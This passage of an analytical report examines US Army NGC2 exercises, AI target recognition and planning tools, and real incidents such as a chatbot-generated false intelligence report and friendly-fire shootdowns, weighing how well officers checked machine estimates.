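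The 4th Infantry Division then built its prototype at Fort Carson, Colorado, through a series of artillery exercises called Ivy Sting. It held five in ten months, up from one a year, according to AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*. The series led to Ivy Mass, a division exercise in May 2026, and then to Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin in July. The 25th Infantry Division held separate exercises, called Lightning Surge, during 2026.

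| Exercise | Units and echelon | AI function | Conditions | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capstone 5, March 2025 | Armoured battalion, linked to brigade, division and corps | None described | Realistic missions at Fort Irwin | Soldiers praised speed and ease of use |
| Ivy Sting 1, September 2025 | One howitzer, an observer and a drone | No target recognition yet | Home firing range | A digital fire mission reached the gun |
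| Ivy Sting 2, November 2025 | Three howitzers; six command nodes | Recognising a tank in drone video | One target in a roughly known place | Faster, by an unmeasured amount |
| Ivy Sting 4, January to February 2026 | Six artillery systems; a cavalry squadron | Unspecified advances in AI applications | Simulated jammer; squadron cut off from the division's cloud | Squadron kept working and later reconnected |
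| Lightning Surge, 2026 | 25th Infantry Division | Data and AI platforms to support decisions | Radios and computers from an earlier upgrade | Vendors demonstrated data sharing |
| Ivy Mass, May 2026 | Two brigades fighting, one in support | Target recognition, supply forecasts, mission planning | Live enemy; cyber and electronic attack | No figures in the Army's account |
| Capstone 6, July 2026 | Division with armoured, Stryker and multinational brigades | Support for commanders' decisions | Desert heat; live and simulated enemy | Under four minutes to process a target |

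Public descriptions of Lightning Surge mostly cover what companies' products did. *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions* (Smith, 2026) mentions demonstrations in which Lockheed Martin's prototype brought targeting data together. *Raft Uses Data, AI Platforms in Army NGC2 Lightning Surge 3 Demo* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Raft's software supported data sharing and joint decision-making.

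The results can't show which of the two divisions had the better software, because the divisions had different radios and different kinds of troops, and practised different tasks. A fair comparison would have needed similar battalions to use both versions for the same mission. That is now less likely, because the Army chose one data layer in June and planned to align the divisions by the end of the year, according to Williams (2026) in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*.

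### Teaching a model that a wreck is a tank

AI target recognition first appeared in Ivy Sting 2. That exercise used three howitzers, up from one in September, according to Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’*. Ellis explained the method in a press call transcribed in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). His team had spent a week training models to label "hulks", the old vehicles that soldiers shoot at on the range, as tanks. A drone sent video to the cloud, a model labelled a hulk as a tank, and the label generated a fire mission for a person to review.

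A reporter asked how much time this saved and how well it identified targets. Ellis said it was faster but that he had no figure. He added that the team had tested it on one target and "kind of" knew where that target was.

This was a good test of the connection between drone and gun, but a poor test of recognition, because a model that labelled every large metal object a tank would have passed. To test recognition, the division would have had to show the model tanks that weren't in its training data, mixed with trucks, tractors and empty ground. Ellis said he wanted to add more targets so that the AI would have to tell them apart.

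A model trained on wrecks could also mistake destroyed tanks for working ones in battle. If an area contains 10 working tanks and 30 destroyed ones, and the model labels all 40 as tanks, three quarters of the targets it identifies will be wrecks. The artillery could waste most of its shells on them unless somebody noticed. Developers can correct this with better training data, and wrecks were a sensible choice for a first live demonstration because they are expendable.

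When a reporter asked whether a human always saw the target before the decision to fire, Ellis said yes, because "we're still early on". The software passed doubtful cases to a person to decide, and a person also checked the labels it assigned with high confidence. Ellis expected the AI to do more of the sorting as the number of video feeds grew, because people who watch many screens get tired.

Welch argued that even false targets take up little time, because soldiers can reject them quickly and no longer have to search everywhere. He is probably right about false targets, but soldiers who search less are also less likely to find the targets the model misses. If the model flags eight of ten tanks and soldiers check only the places it flags, they won't find the other two. Neither man gave a rate for false alarms or misses.

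Welch also said that soldiers' responses to the software's recommendations help train the models. This saves labelling thousands of images by hand, but any false label that a tired soldier accepts also becomes training data. Training on what a patrol or a second drone later found at the site would avoid this but take longer.

### "The hour-long staff meeting"

After Ivy Sting 4, Ellis said he could get the information he needed from the software and no longer had to "have the hour-long staff meeting" to hear how each unit was doing. He told reporters this was because the artillery, logistics and intelligence officers can all see the same data (Defense One, *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype*).

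This could save a lot of staff time, since an hour-long meeting of 20 officers takes up 20 hours and many headquarters hold one or two a day. The information is also fresher. A commander who looks at the screen at 6:40 can learn that six vehicles have left a village without waiting for the eight o'clock briefing.

How much the commander loses without the meeting depends on what it was for. If officers used it to read out fuel percentages, he loses nothing. In the invented battalion, though, the valuable part of the logistics officer's advice was that the afternoon move couldn't go ahead unless fuel trucks left by 9:00. The commander can't see that deadline on a screen showing five hours of fuel unless a person or program has worked it out. A meeting also gives the intelligence officer a chance to object when the operations officer assumes that the wood is empty. If each looks at the same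 map alone, they may not discover that they read it differently.

In Ivy Sting 2 the division still held its regular boards and meetings, but with the participants spread across separate command posts. Ellis said Wednesday's sessions were already very different from Monday's. His later remark therefore seems to describe only the routine update, not all staff discussion. It is also one commander's impression of a system he was responsible for developing. Nobody has published a comparison of his decisions, or his knowledge of the battle, with and without the routine update.

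Other headquarters may find the change harder than the 4th Infantry Division did, which had a year of practice and company engineers on hand to fix problems. Myers (2026) reports in *The Army wants its units to use more data* that many units aren't built to use more data.

### Fuel and ammunition sensors

In Ivy Sting 4, the division fitted a tank, a Bradley fighting vehicle and several Strykers with sensors that sent fuel and ammunition levels directly to NGC2. Logistics soldiers no longer had to count supplies and write reports for those vehicles, and staff could use the same data to order more. Other sensors tracked soldiers' vital signs, which a commander could use to judge how many were still able to fight.

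These sensors address the problem of late reports, which can ruin a fuel forecast, but the forecast still depends on an assumption about what the unit will do next.

Readings from only a few vehicles may also not represent the whole battalion. Suppose six of a battalion's 60 vehicles have sensors and average 70 per cent fuel because they have spent the morning in reserve, while the other 54 average 45 per cent. The battalion's average is then 47.5 per cent, so a forecast based only on the six would overstate its fuel by almost half. Ellis wanted to extend the sensors to a whole battalion in the next exercise, which would largely remove this problem.

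By May, commanders at Ivy Mass were making more use of "predictive sustainment", the Army's term for forecasting supplies, according to *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026). The Army could check such forecasts against the fuel that the trucks have pumped by evening, but Bailey and Walker give no accuracy figures. If the Army has these figures, publishing them would be the quickest way to show that at least one kind of machine estimate deserves officers' trust.

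### When the links failed

The division also practised losing its connections. In Ivy Sting 4, the 4th Squadron of the 10th Cavalry Regiment had no satellite feed and had to find a simulated jammer and destroy it with mortars. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, said his soldiers were essentially cut off from the division's cloud but could still follow the battle and carry out their tasks within the squadron. After they removed the jammer, data flowed "seamlessly" in both directions again.

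This result is encouraging because a squadron that can't see the battlefield without the cloud would be of little use in a serious war. The U.S. Army's *4th Infantry Division showcases Ivy Sting 4* (2026) adds that the squadron tested various technologies in these conditions. But Scott's remark is about the flow of data, and the merged map could still have been wrong. For example, if the squadron and the division had each spotted the same enemy vehicles while disconnected, the software could have counted them twice when the connection returned.

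After the exercise, the Army's test command planned to examine in later events how the data layer and the cloud work together when connections are poor or absent, according to GAO. It also wanted to examine the system's vulnerabilities more closely.

Ivy Mass was the larger test. Two brigades manoeuvred between Fort Carson and the Piñon Canyon training area against a live opposing force, while a red team of soldiers and specialists, playing hostile hackers and jammers, attacked the network. To keep working without the cloud, the division used certain vehicles as hubs, with computers that ran applications locally for other vehicles, called spokes. Ellis's Stryker was the main hub. A tank that lost its connection to the cloud could still open an application if it could reach a hub. If the enemy destroyed or jammed the hub as well, the tank's crew would have only what was on their own devices.

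Bailey and Walker list the aims of Ivy Mass as quicker decisions, less mental effort for soldiers and systems that stay available under attack. They don't report how long any system was down or what officers did with estimates that had stopped updating. The second omission matters more for trust, because crews can switch to the radio when they notice a lost connection, but an officer who misses it may keep using an hour-old enemy position.

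### Faster and heavier fire at Capstone 6

Capstone 6 was the largest of these exercises. Ellis counted about 8,900 people, and the organisers about 10,000, along with more than 90 technologies, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. The 4th Infantry Division brought an armoured brigade, a Stryker brigade and parts of its aviation and supply brigades, and a multinational brigade fought alongside them. They fought the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which the division had also fought in 1997.

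Many of the forces existed only in computers. EIN Presswire's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* describes a team of more than 100 people who simulated additional enemy units, neighbouring American divisions and parts of III Armored Corps. This gave the division headquarters a battle of realistic size without putting tens of thousands more soldiers in the desert. It may also have given the software cleaner data than a real battle would, since simulated drones don't have problems such as dusty lenses unless programmers include them.

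Ellis said at a conference in August that processing a target took under four minutes, and that an officer in a command post had seen a 60 per cent increase in the volume of artillery and other fire. The officer didn't know exactly why, according to Ellis, but Ellis attributed much of the increase to better targeting and use of data.

The first figure is useful if a target is moving. A vehicle at 20 kilometres an hour covers 1.3 kilometres in four minutes, so every minute saved makes a hit more likely. However, AFCEA's report of the speech doesn't specify when the timing began and ended. Taking four minutes to reach the order to fire would be impressive if counted from the first sighting, but much less so if counted from the target's approval.

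The 60 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Ellis described fire that the officer "had coming at him", which could mean that he was being fired on or that he was watching requests come in. AFCEA's report also doesn't give the baseline, which could be an earlier exercise, another unit or the officer's memory.

A division can fire more missions without engaging more real targets. Suppose it fires 100 missions, 80 of them at real targets. With new software it fires 160, a rise of 60 per cent, but only half are at real targets. It still engages 80 real targets, and its wasted missions rise from 20 to 80. If the share of missions at real targets had stayed the same, it would have engaged 128. Ellis's figure is compatible with either result.

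The organisers also concentrated on speed. DVIDS's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* quotes Lieutenant Colonel Rangel, who worked on command-and-control support, as saying that the exercise let the Army evaluate how quickly data moved and how that helped commanders coordinate. The closing announcement, in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), claims that NGC2 has shortened the time between finding a target and hitting it, but gives no figures.

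A simulator holds the exact position of every simulated vehicle, so the Army could have used the exercise to test accuracy by measuring how far each enemy symbol on a commander's screen was from its true position, as the RAID researchers did. The published accounts contain no such comparison.

### Allied forces

British, Australian, New Zealand and Canadian forces took part in Capstone 6. Earlier in the year, according to the Army's test command, the division had integrated data with multinational partners. In August the division flew to Indonesia to connect NGC2 with regional allies' systems during another exercise.

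These accounts list the allies as participants but give no separate results for them, so they don't show whether an officer in the multinational brigade saw the same enemy map as an American officer, or trusted it as much. If security rules remove some American intelligence from a partner's screen, a road may look empty only because the partner isn't allowed to see what is on it. An allied commander would be right to rely on such a map less than an American commander does.

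### Dynamic Front and the goal of 90 to 95 per cent agreement

During Dynamic Front 2026, an exercise in Europe with nearly 2,000 American and almost 4,000 allied personnel, soldiers tried out an AI system that the Army had built itself. Dagens reports that the software was still in beta. It sorted large amounts of data and could link, for example, shipping activity, power cuts and supply deliveries as possible signs that an enemy was preparing to attack.

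Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands the unit responsible for such work in Europe, expected that a war there would require processing 1,500 or more targets a day, or more than one a minute. He called this "beyond the human scope". He thought the software's main advantage was that it could retain and connect details from thousands of reports, a job that takes analysts weeks.

Analysts reviewed the output at several stages, and officers wanted AI and human assessments to agree in as many as 90 to 95 per cent of cases. The number of analysts needed depends on how long each target takes to review. At four minutes each, 1,500 targets need 100 hours of work, or about 13 people on eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, they need 750 hours, or 94 people. A headquarters with too few analysts will probably spend less time on each target, and a person who approves one every few seconds can't properly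 check them.

Agreement between analysts and the software is a convenient measure because officers can calculate it the same day, whereas they may never learn whether a set of power cuts was part of an enemy's preparations. It also has some value as a warning. If good analysts and the software disagree half of the time, something is badly wrong, and a sudden fall in agreement could mean that the enemy has changed its behaviour or a data feed has failed.

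But high agreement doesn't mean the software is accurate. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 sites, 50 of which hide a missile launcher, and find 40 of the launchers with no false alarms. A program that labels every site "no launcher" would find no launchers, yet it would agree with the analysts at 960 sites, or 96 per cent, which exceeds the Army's goal.

A better program can also score lower on this measure. If each question has only two possible answers and the analysts are right 85 per cent of the time, a program that is always right will agree with them only 85 per cent of the time and miss the goal. A program that agrees with them 95 per cent of the time will be right only 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Developers who train software to raise its agreement will also teach it to copy the analysts' errors.

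Deception makes this worse, because an inflatable decoy tank that fools both the analysts and the software counts as a success. If the two agreed on 95 per cent of 1,500 targets a day, they would disagree on 75. Analysts could investigate those 75 carefully, but any decoys that fooled both would be among the other 1,425.

The order of work also matters, because an analyst who sees the software's answer first may simply accept it. That would raise agreement without making the analyst or the software more accurate. Dagens doesn't report the order. In a fairer test, analysts would write down their own assessments before seeing the software's, and the organisers would place some of the targets themselves so that they could score both the analysts and the software against known answers.

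### A brigade staff at Fort Polk

The most detailed account of officers catching an AI's mistakes comes from outside the NGC2 exercises. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie served on the staff of a 101st Airborne Division brigade during a rotation at the Army's training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Their article for West Point's Modern War Institute describes how they used AI to plan.

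In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for about 20 minutes, and the intelligence and artillery officers added details. Software transcribed the conversation, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the Army's standard format. The captains consider this the most important use they found, because commanders think aloud, and staffs lose time and sometimes meaning when they turn that speech into formal orders.

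The staff also used AI to find tasks, limits and deadlines in the division's order, and sent a warning order to the battalions within an hour. Other tools prepared a first analysis of the mission and drafted timelines and tables as the plan changed. The brigade's executive officer had AI write awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

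The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Army planners try to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to subordinate units. If a brigade has 72 hours before an attack, 23 hours of planning leaves the battalions 49. The captains believe the brigade planned considerably faster than most brigades do at a training centre, though no second staff planned the same operations without AI for comparison.

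The captains didn't let AI propose courses of action, state the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fire, accept risk or sign orders. The plans officer developed the courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer. The captains call this the most important finding of the rotation and think that AI would have corrupted the process if they had let it do more.

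The captains base that judgement on doctrine and experience. The brigade never tried AI on these tasks, so the rotation couldn't show what harm it would have done. The Army Research Laboratory is developing COA-GPT on the opposite assumption, that software can usefully propose courses of action. Still, the AI's performance on easier work gives the captains good reason for caution.

The AI named the wrong units and reversed phase lines, the lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate an advance. It also invented plausible names for control measures that weren't in the original order. Its estimates of movement times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. In the hypothetical battalion, an error of that size could have led the artillery to stop firing at 6:40 when the company it was supporting wouldn't arrive until 7:10. The company would then have crossed open ground without artillery fire to suppress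 the defenders, who would have had half an hour's warning.

The text looked polished and had no obvious signs of error. The section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat the output as already checked. This is the clearest example of good reliance in these exercises. The officers kept the draft, which saved them hours, and rejected the false parts.

The captains could report only the errors that somebody found. Two officers can estimate the rest by checking the same draft separately and comparing their results. If one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, the second officer has found half of the first officer's errors. He has therefore probably found about half of all errors, which suggests a total of 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for anyone to see.

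The errors on the captains' list are all false statements, with no omissions such as a task in the division's order that the AI left out. The tool may have left nothing out, or the officers may not have noticed. A missing task is harder to spot than a reversed phase line because the officer has to remember what should have been there. An omission at the start of planning could also affect the work that the captains reserve for people, since a commander can't frame a problem correctly without knowing all his tasks.

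The conditions at Fort Polk also favoured the software, which ran on connected, unclassified networks that no enemy was attacking. The captains warn that cloud-based tools may not work in combat, and want staffs to practise planning without them. They also recommend naming a person to check each kind of product and keeping a single current version of every document. In their view, a brigade that adopts AI without such rules is worse off than one without AI.

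### "Ready to scale"

Army leaders judged NGC2 ready to scale on 29 July 2026, at the end of Capstone 6. Ellis was more cautious, calling the system "functional but not optimized" (Terrill, 2026, *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*). He planned to spend another year refining how his division fights with it. Defense Daily's *Army Readies To Scale NGC2* reports that officials acknowledged "some challenges" alongside the successes.

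The two descriptions don't contradict each other, because a system can be good enough to give to more units and still need a lot of work. The case for moving quickly is that units waiting for a perfect system have to keep using the Army's existing software, which has serious faults of its own. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, found problems with reliability, training and usability in the older command-post software but judged it able to survive cyber attack. Dan Driscoll, the Secretary of the Army, argued that moving too slowly is the biggest risk.

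This argument is strongest for the radios and the shared map, which soldiers have now used in the field for months. It is weaker for estimates of the enemy, because a false enemy symbol looks the same as a true one, whereas an officer soon notices a failed radio. The Army could give more units the network while still treating the AI estimates as experimental, and tell officers which parts of the screen show those estimates.

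GAO found that the Army's practice of collecting soldiers' feedback and adjusting the product as it went generally matched that of leading companies. Its criticism concerned cost and schedule. The full set of equipment for the 4th Infantry Division costs more than $1 billion. At that price, equipping eleven divisions would cost over $11 billion, although officials expect the cost to vary by type of division. GAO asked the Army for a detailed schedule and a cost estimate for the whole effort, and the Pentagon agreed to both. The audit did not set out to assess whether the AI was accurate or how officers used it.

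The Army's test command came closer to addressing those questions in its detailed evaluations of several exercises, which included soldiers' observations. According to GAO's summary of the evaluation from early 2026, the testers noted advances in AI applications, but the summary contains no error rates. If the Army releases these evaluations, they will probably be the best source of evidence on trust and reliance.

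DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list NGC2 among Army programmes. The report covers the year to September 2025, which included Capstone 5 but ended before most of the Ivy Stings, so the omission isn't a judgement on the system. DOT&E stopped overseeing the older command-post software in July 2025 because the tests needed to decide on its deployment were complete.

The same report gives an example of an independent check, the Army's test of a new radar-warning receiver for helicopters. DOT&E approved the test plan, and its staff watched the test. Crews flew two Apaches against threats on a test range, while testers measured how long pilots took to respond to an alert and surveyed them about their workload. DOT&E still said the helicopters had flown too few hours to establish how reliable the receiver would be on long missions. None of the public accounts of NGC2 describes a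 test in which an outside body approves the plan and someone records how people respond to the machine's warnings.

Congress's final defence bill for fiscal year 2026 included a provision to withhold half of the NGC2 money until the Army explained its plans for buying, testing, integrating and fielding the system, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*.

In 1997 the Army's test command compared the digital brigade with ordinary units that had fought the same opponent, and found no significant improvement. Capstone 6 involved the same division, regiment and desert, so a similar comparison was possible. In its announcement, the Army did not compare losses, ground taken or missions completed with those of a division that used the older systems.

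Less than two months after Capstone 6, III Armored Corps at Fort Hood, Texas, was receiving a basic version of NGC2. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, describes the corps as the first unit to give up an older network for the prototype under a new fielding process. A division testing a prototype can keep its old system running and check the new one against it, but a headquarters that has given up its old network loses that way of noticing errors.

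## Errors in real operations

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot, and the claim about the cargo was false. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Such reports feed into a staff's running estimate of the enemy, so an error in one can affect a commander's decision even if the staff's own software works perfectly.

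### The Chinese ship

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had intelligence from its Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports, citing CNN's sources, that the analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest. The sources said the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

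Accounts differ on where the chatbot got the secret material. Hindustan Times reports that the chatbot combined it from government holdings, whereas The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst entered it. An analyst who chose the documents could have compared the chatbot's answer with them. If the chatbot found them itself, the analyst would first have had to ask which passages it used.

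Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that two said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They discovered the chatbot's part in it, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

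The commanders apparently didn't know that a machine had reached the conclusion, so their mistake doesn't fit the usual description of automation bias. They relied on a colleague's report in a format that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, as Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out. Teaching commanders to be wary of chatbots would not have helped them unless the report had also labeled the conclusions that came from one.

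Sending up aircraft before anyone had checked the report may have been justified, because aircraft can turn back, and waiting could have let the ship reach port if the cargo had been real. A boarding is much harder to undo. The weakness was that no one examined the report closely until so late. It would help to know whether a planned safeguard worked, such as a required final review of the intelligence before every boarding, or one officer happened to be suspicious. If it depended on one officer, the next false report may get through.

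CNN's account depends on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered its request for comment. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* attributes the story to the Department of War, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it only to CNN and its four sources. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The military has published no findings, and TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding force, or whether the analyst knew about the error.

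The same sources also complained that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying their output, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Some officials said that AI was putting analysts under pressure to work faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. One source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. The lack of a common standard is the easiest of these complaints for an outsider to believe, because several officials described it and the Pentagon could disprove it by publishing a standard, if it had one. The remark about younger analysts is an impression, with no figures to support it.

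Justin Lynch, a defence specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the chatbot wasn't designed for targeting and probably shouldn't have had this role. The criticism is reasonable, but the Pentagon's AI strategy aims to give such models to three million people, many of whom will use them for whatever work they have.

### The school in Minab

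On 28 February 2026 a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, including about 123 children, according to The Western Journal. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* gives a toll of 175 to 180.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that his forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets. According to Particle.news, he insisted that people had approved the strike. The military therefore accepts that AI played a part in the campaign's targeting, but its role in choosing this building is much less certain.

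Sources describing the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. Air Force Times reports that the inquiries then focused on whether a person had verified the target. An outdated record could have misled a staff without any AI. Lynch compared the case to the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which resulted from bad map information.

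A later account gives the software a larger role. Officials involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that old intelligence, flawed imagery and overreliance on the Maven Smart System had all contributed, according to The Western Journal. Maven combines intelligence and helps staffs select targets. This is the most direct claim that officers trusted a machine too much, but it comes from unnamed officials describing an internal review. "Overreliance" could mean that officers skipped a required check, in which case a commander should enforce the rules, or that the rules never required one and need to change.

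The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* refers to a missed note identifying one target as a school. If the headline is right, evidence against the target was available, and missing it would fit the definition of overreliance much better than trusting an old record that nobody had reason to doubt.

Tyler Saltsman, the head of EdgeRunner AI, said that "AI was wrong" because it lacked constant training on the latest military data. He sells military AI models, so he has a commercial interest in that explanation. The explanation also fits poorly with the preliminary findings. If the agency's database still listed the building as a military site, a newly trained model that consulted it could have made the same mistake.

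Cooper and his critics can both be right about human approval. Suppose an officer sees a target's coordinates, an old photograph and the words "military compound", and approves the strike. A person has made the decision, but he has only confirmed that the target matches the record. To verify the target, he would have needed a recent image or another source that didn't draw on the same database.

On 16 September 2026 witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Critics were mainly concerned about speed. Air Force Times cites a Washington Post report that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign and helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate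 doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work at once and planners may have examined some targets months earlier. Central Command could answer much of the criticism by publishing how long its staff spent on each target and how many they rejected.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, he also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A headquarters short of trained targeting staff has more reason to rely on software and fewer people able to check it. The shortage began before the current AI tools, so removing them wouldn't solve it.

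Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A source familiar with current policies told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. A more specific rule could, for example, require an officer to look at an image less than a month old before approving a strike on a building.

### Friendly aircraft in 2003 and 2024

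Official inquiries have published much fuller findings about two shootdowns by Patriot, an American air-defence system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members. The battery's screen had shown an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar, heading straight for the battery. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and fired after getting no reply.

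The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) identifies several contributing factors. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The soldiers had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised responding to general threats more than spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The inquiry thought that if the soldiers had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

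The soldiers checked for a transponder reply before they fired, but this couldn't distinguish an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, because neither would have replied. Another unit's radar track could have helped, but the battery was missing the equipment it needed to receive that data.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a review by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people have no time to discuss each track. But in 2003 Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare misidentification was likely to happen. The task force recommended giving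 operators more control and improving the links between air-defence units.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at two of the carrier's own jets in about a minute. It hit the first and missed the second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*. A legal officer elsewhere in the carrier's group noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly aircraft, on a contact that others had identified as an anti-ship missile. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy investigation found that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

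According to The Washington Times (2025), the investigators found that the cruiser's commanding officer had "low situational awareness", that his team couldn't help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". These findings concern people's judgement, so they are weak evidence about automation. But they show that a late correction is of little use. Someone in the group could see that the contact was friendly, but the cruiser needed only a minute to fire both missiles.

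### How the checks failed, and how often

| Case | What could have exposed the error | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | The intelligence behind the chatbot's answer | Long enough to get aircraft into the air |
| School in Minab, 2026 | A current record or image of the building | Not public |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Tracks from other air-defence units | About a minute |
| Jets near USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Friendly symbols seen elsewhere in the group | A minute or less |

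A detailed case report can show where a check failed and how it might be fixed. In the case of the Chinese ship, somebody had time to look at the underlying intelligence before the aircraft took off. The Patriot crew had no time for this, so most of their safeguards had to be in place beforehand, in the software's criteria, their training and the radio links.

Investigators also know the outcome. A commander looking at dozens of symbols doesn't know which one an inquiry will later examine, and a check that looks obvious afterwards may be one of twenty he could have made. A fair inquiry has to establish what he could see at the time and how often the same symbol had been right before.

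Case reports can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct estimates there were for each wrong one. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Dividing one false report about a ship by the number of prompts wouldn't give a meaningful error rate, because most of the prompts may have concerned emails or budgets, the analyst may have used another tool, and other errors may have gone unnoticed.

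Successful uses of AI seldom become public, partly because the intelligence is secret and partly because routine correct reports, such as one about a cargo ship, aren't newsworthy. Patriot is an exception, because the Defense Science Board's task force also counted its successes. The task force judged that the system had definitely or probably stopped all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged, so the airmen's deaths alone give a very incomplete view of the system.

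Publicity can make AI look less accurate than people when it is actually more accurate. Suppose that people make 20 errors in 1,000 intelligence reports and AI makes 10. If the press reports one in twenty of the human errors but half of the AI errors, because AI makes a better story, the public will hear of one human error and five AI errors. Secrecy could have the opposite effect if a military that is promoting AI hides the software's errors more carefully than its officers' errors.

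The cases also provide little evidence about underreliance. If an officer follows a false warning, he may send armed men towards a ship, and people will ask why. If he ignores a correct warning and the ship sails on, probably nobody will connect the ship with the warning. A collection of incidents will therefore contain many more examples of officers trusting software too much than too little, even if underreliance is more common.

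These reports also cannot show whether AI made an error more likely, since people misidentify targets without it too. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually reduce civilian deaths. He cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan, which attributed about half of the casualties it examined to misidentification. Testing whether AI made an error more likely at Minab would require a comparison with a staff that had the same outdated database and number of targets but no Maven.

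Software that lowers the error rate can still lead to more mistakes if it helps a staff select more targets. A staff that selects 100 targets a day and gets 2 per cent wrong makes two mistakes a day. If software helps it select 1,000 a day and 1 per cent are wrong, it makes ten. AI could therefore halve the error rate and still put more civilians in danger.

The military could measure the error rate in its intelligence reports without waiting for another near miss. If reports were labelled to show where AI had helped, reviewers could trace each conclusion in a random sample back to its sources. Six wrong reports in a sample of 200 would suggest an error rate of 3 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 6 per cent. Comparing these reports with ones written without AI would take about 1,500 of each kind, on similar subjects and of similar difficulty, to distinguish reliably between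 error rates of 3 and 5 per cent.

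## What field trials can measure that wargames cannot

The organisers of a trial can count every estimate, right or wrong, and record what each officer did with it, which nobody can do from incident reports. They can run the trial as a wargame or in the field. Field conditions put strains on officers that may change how they use software, but a wargame makes it much easier to find out what caused a result.

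### Why RAID's researchers chose simulation

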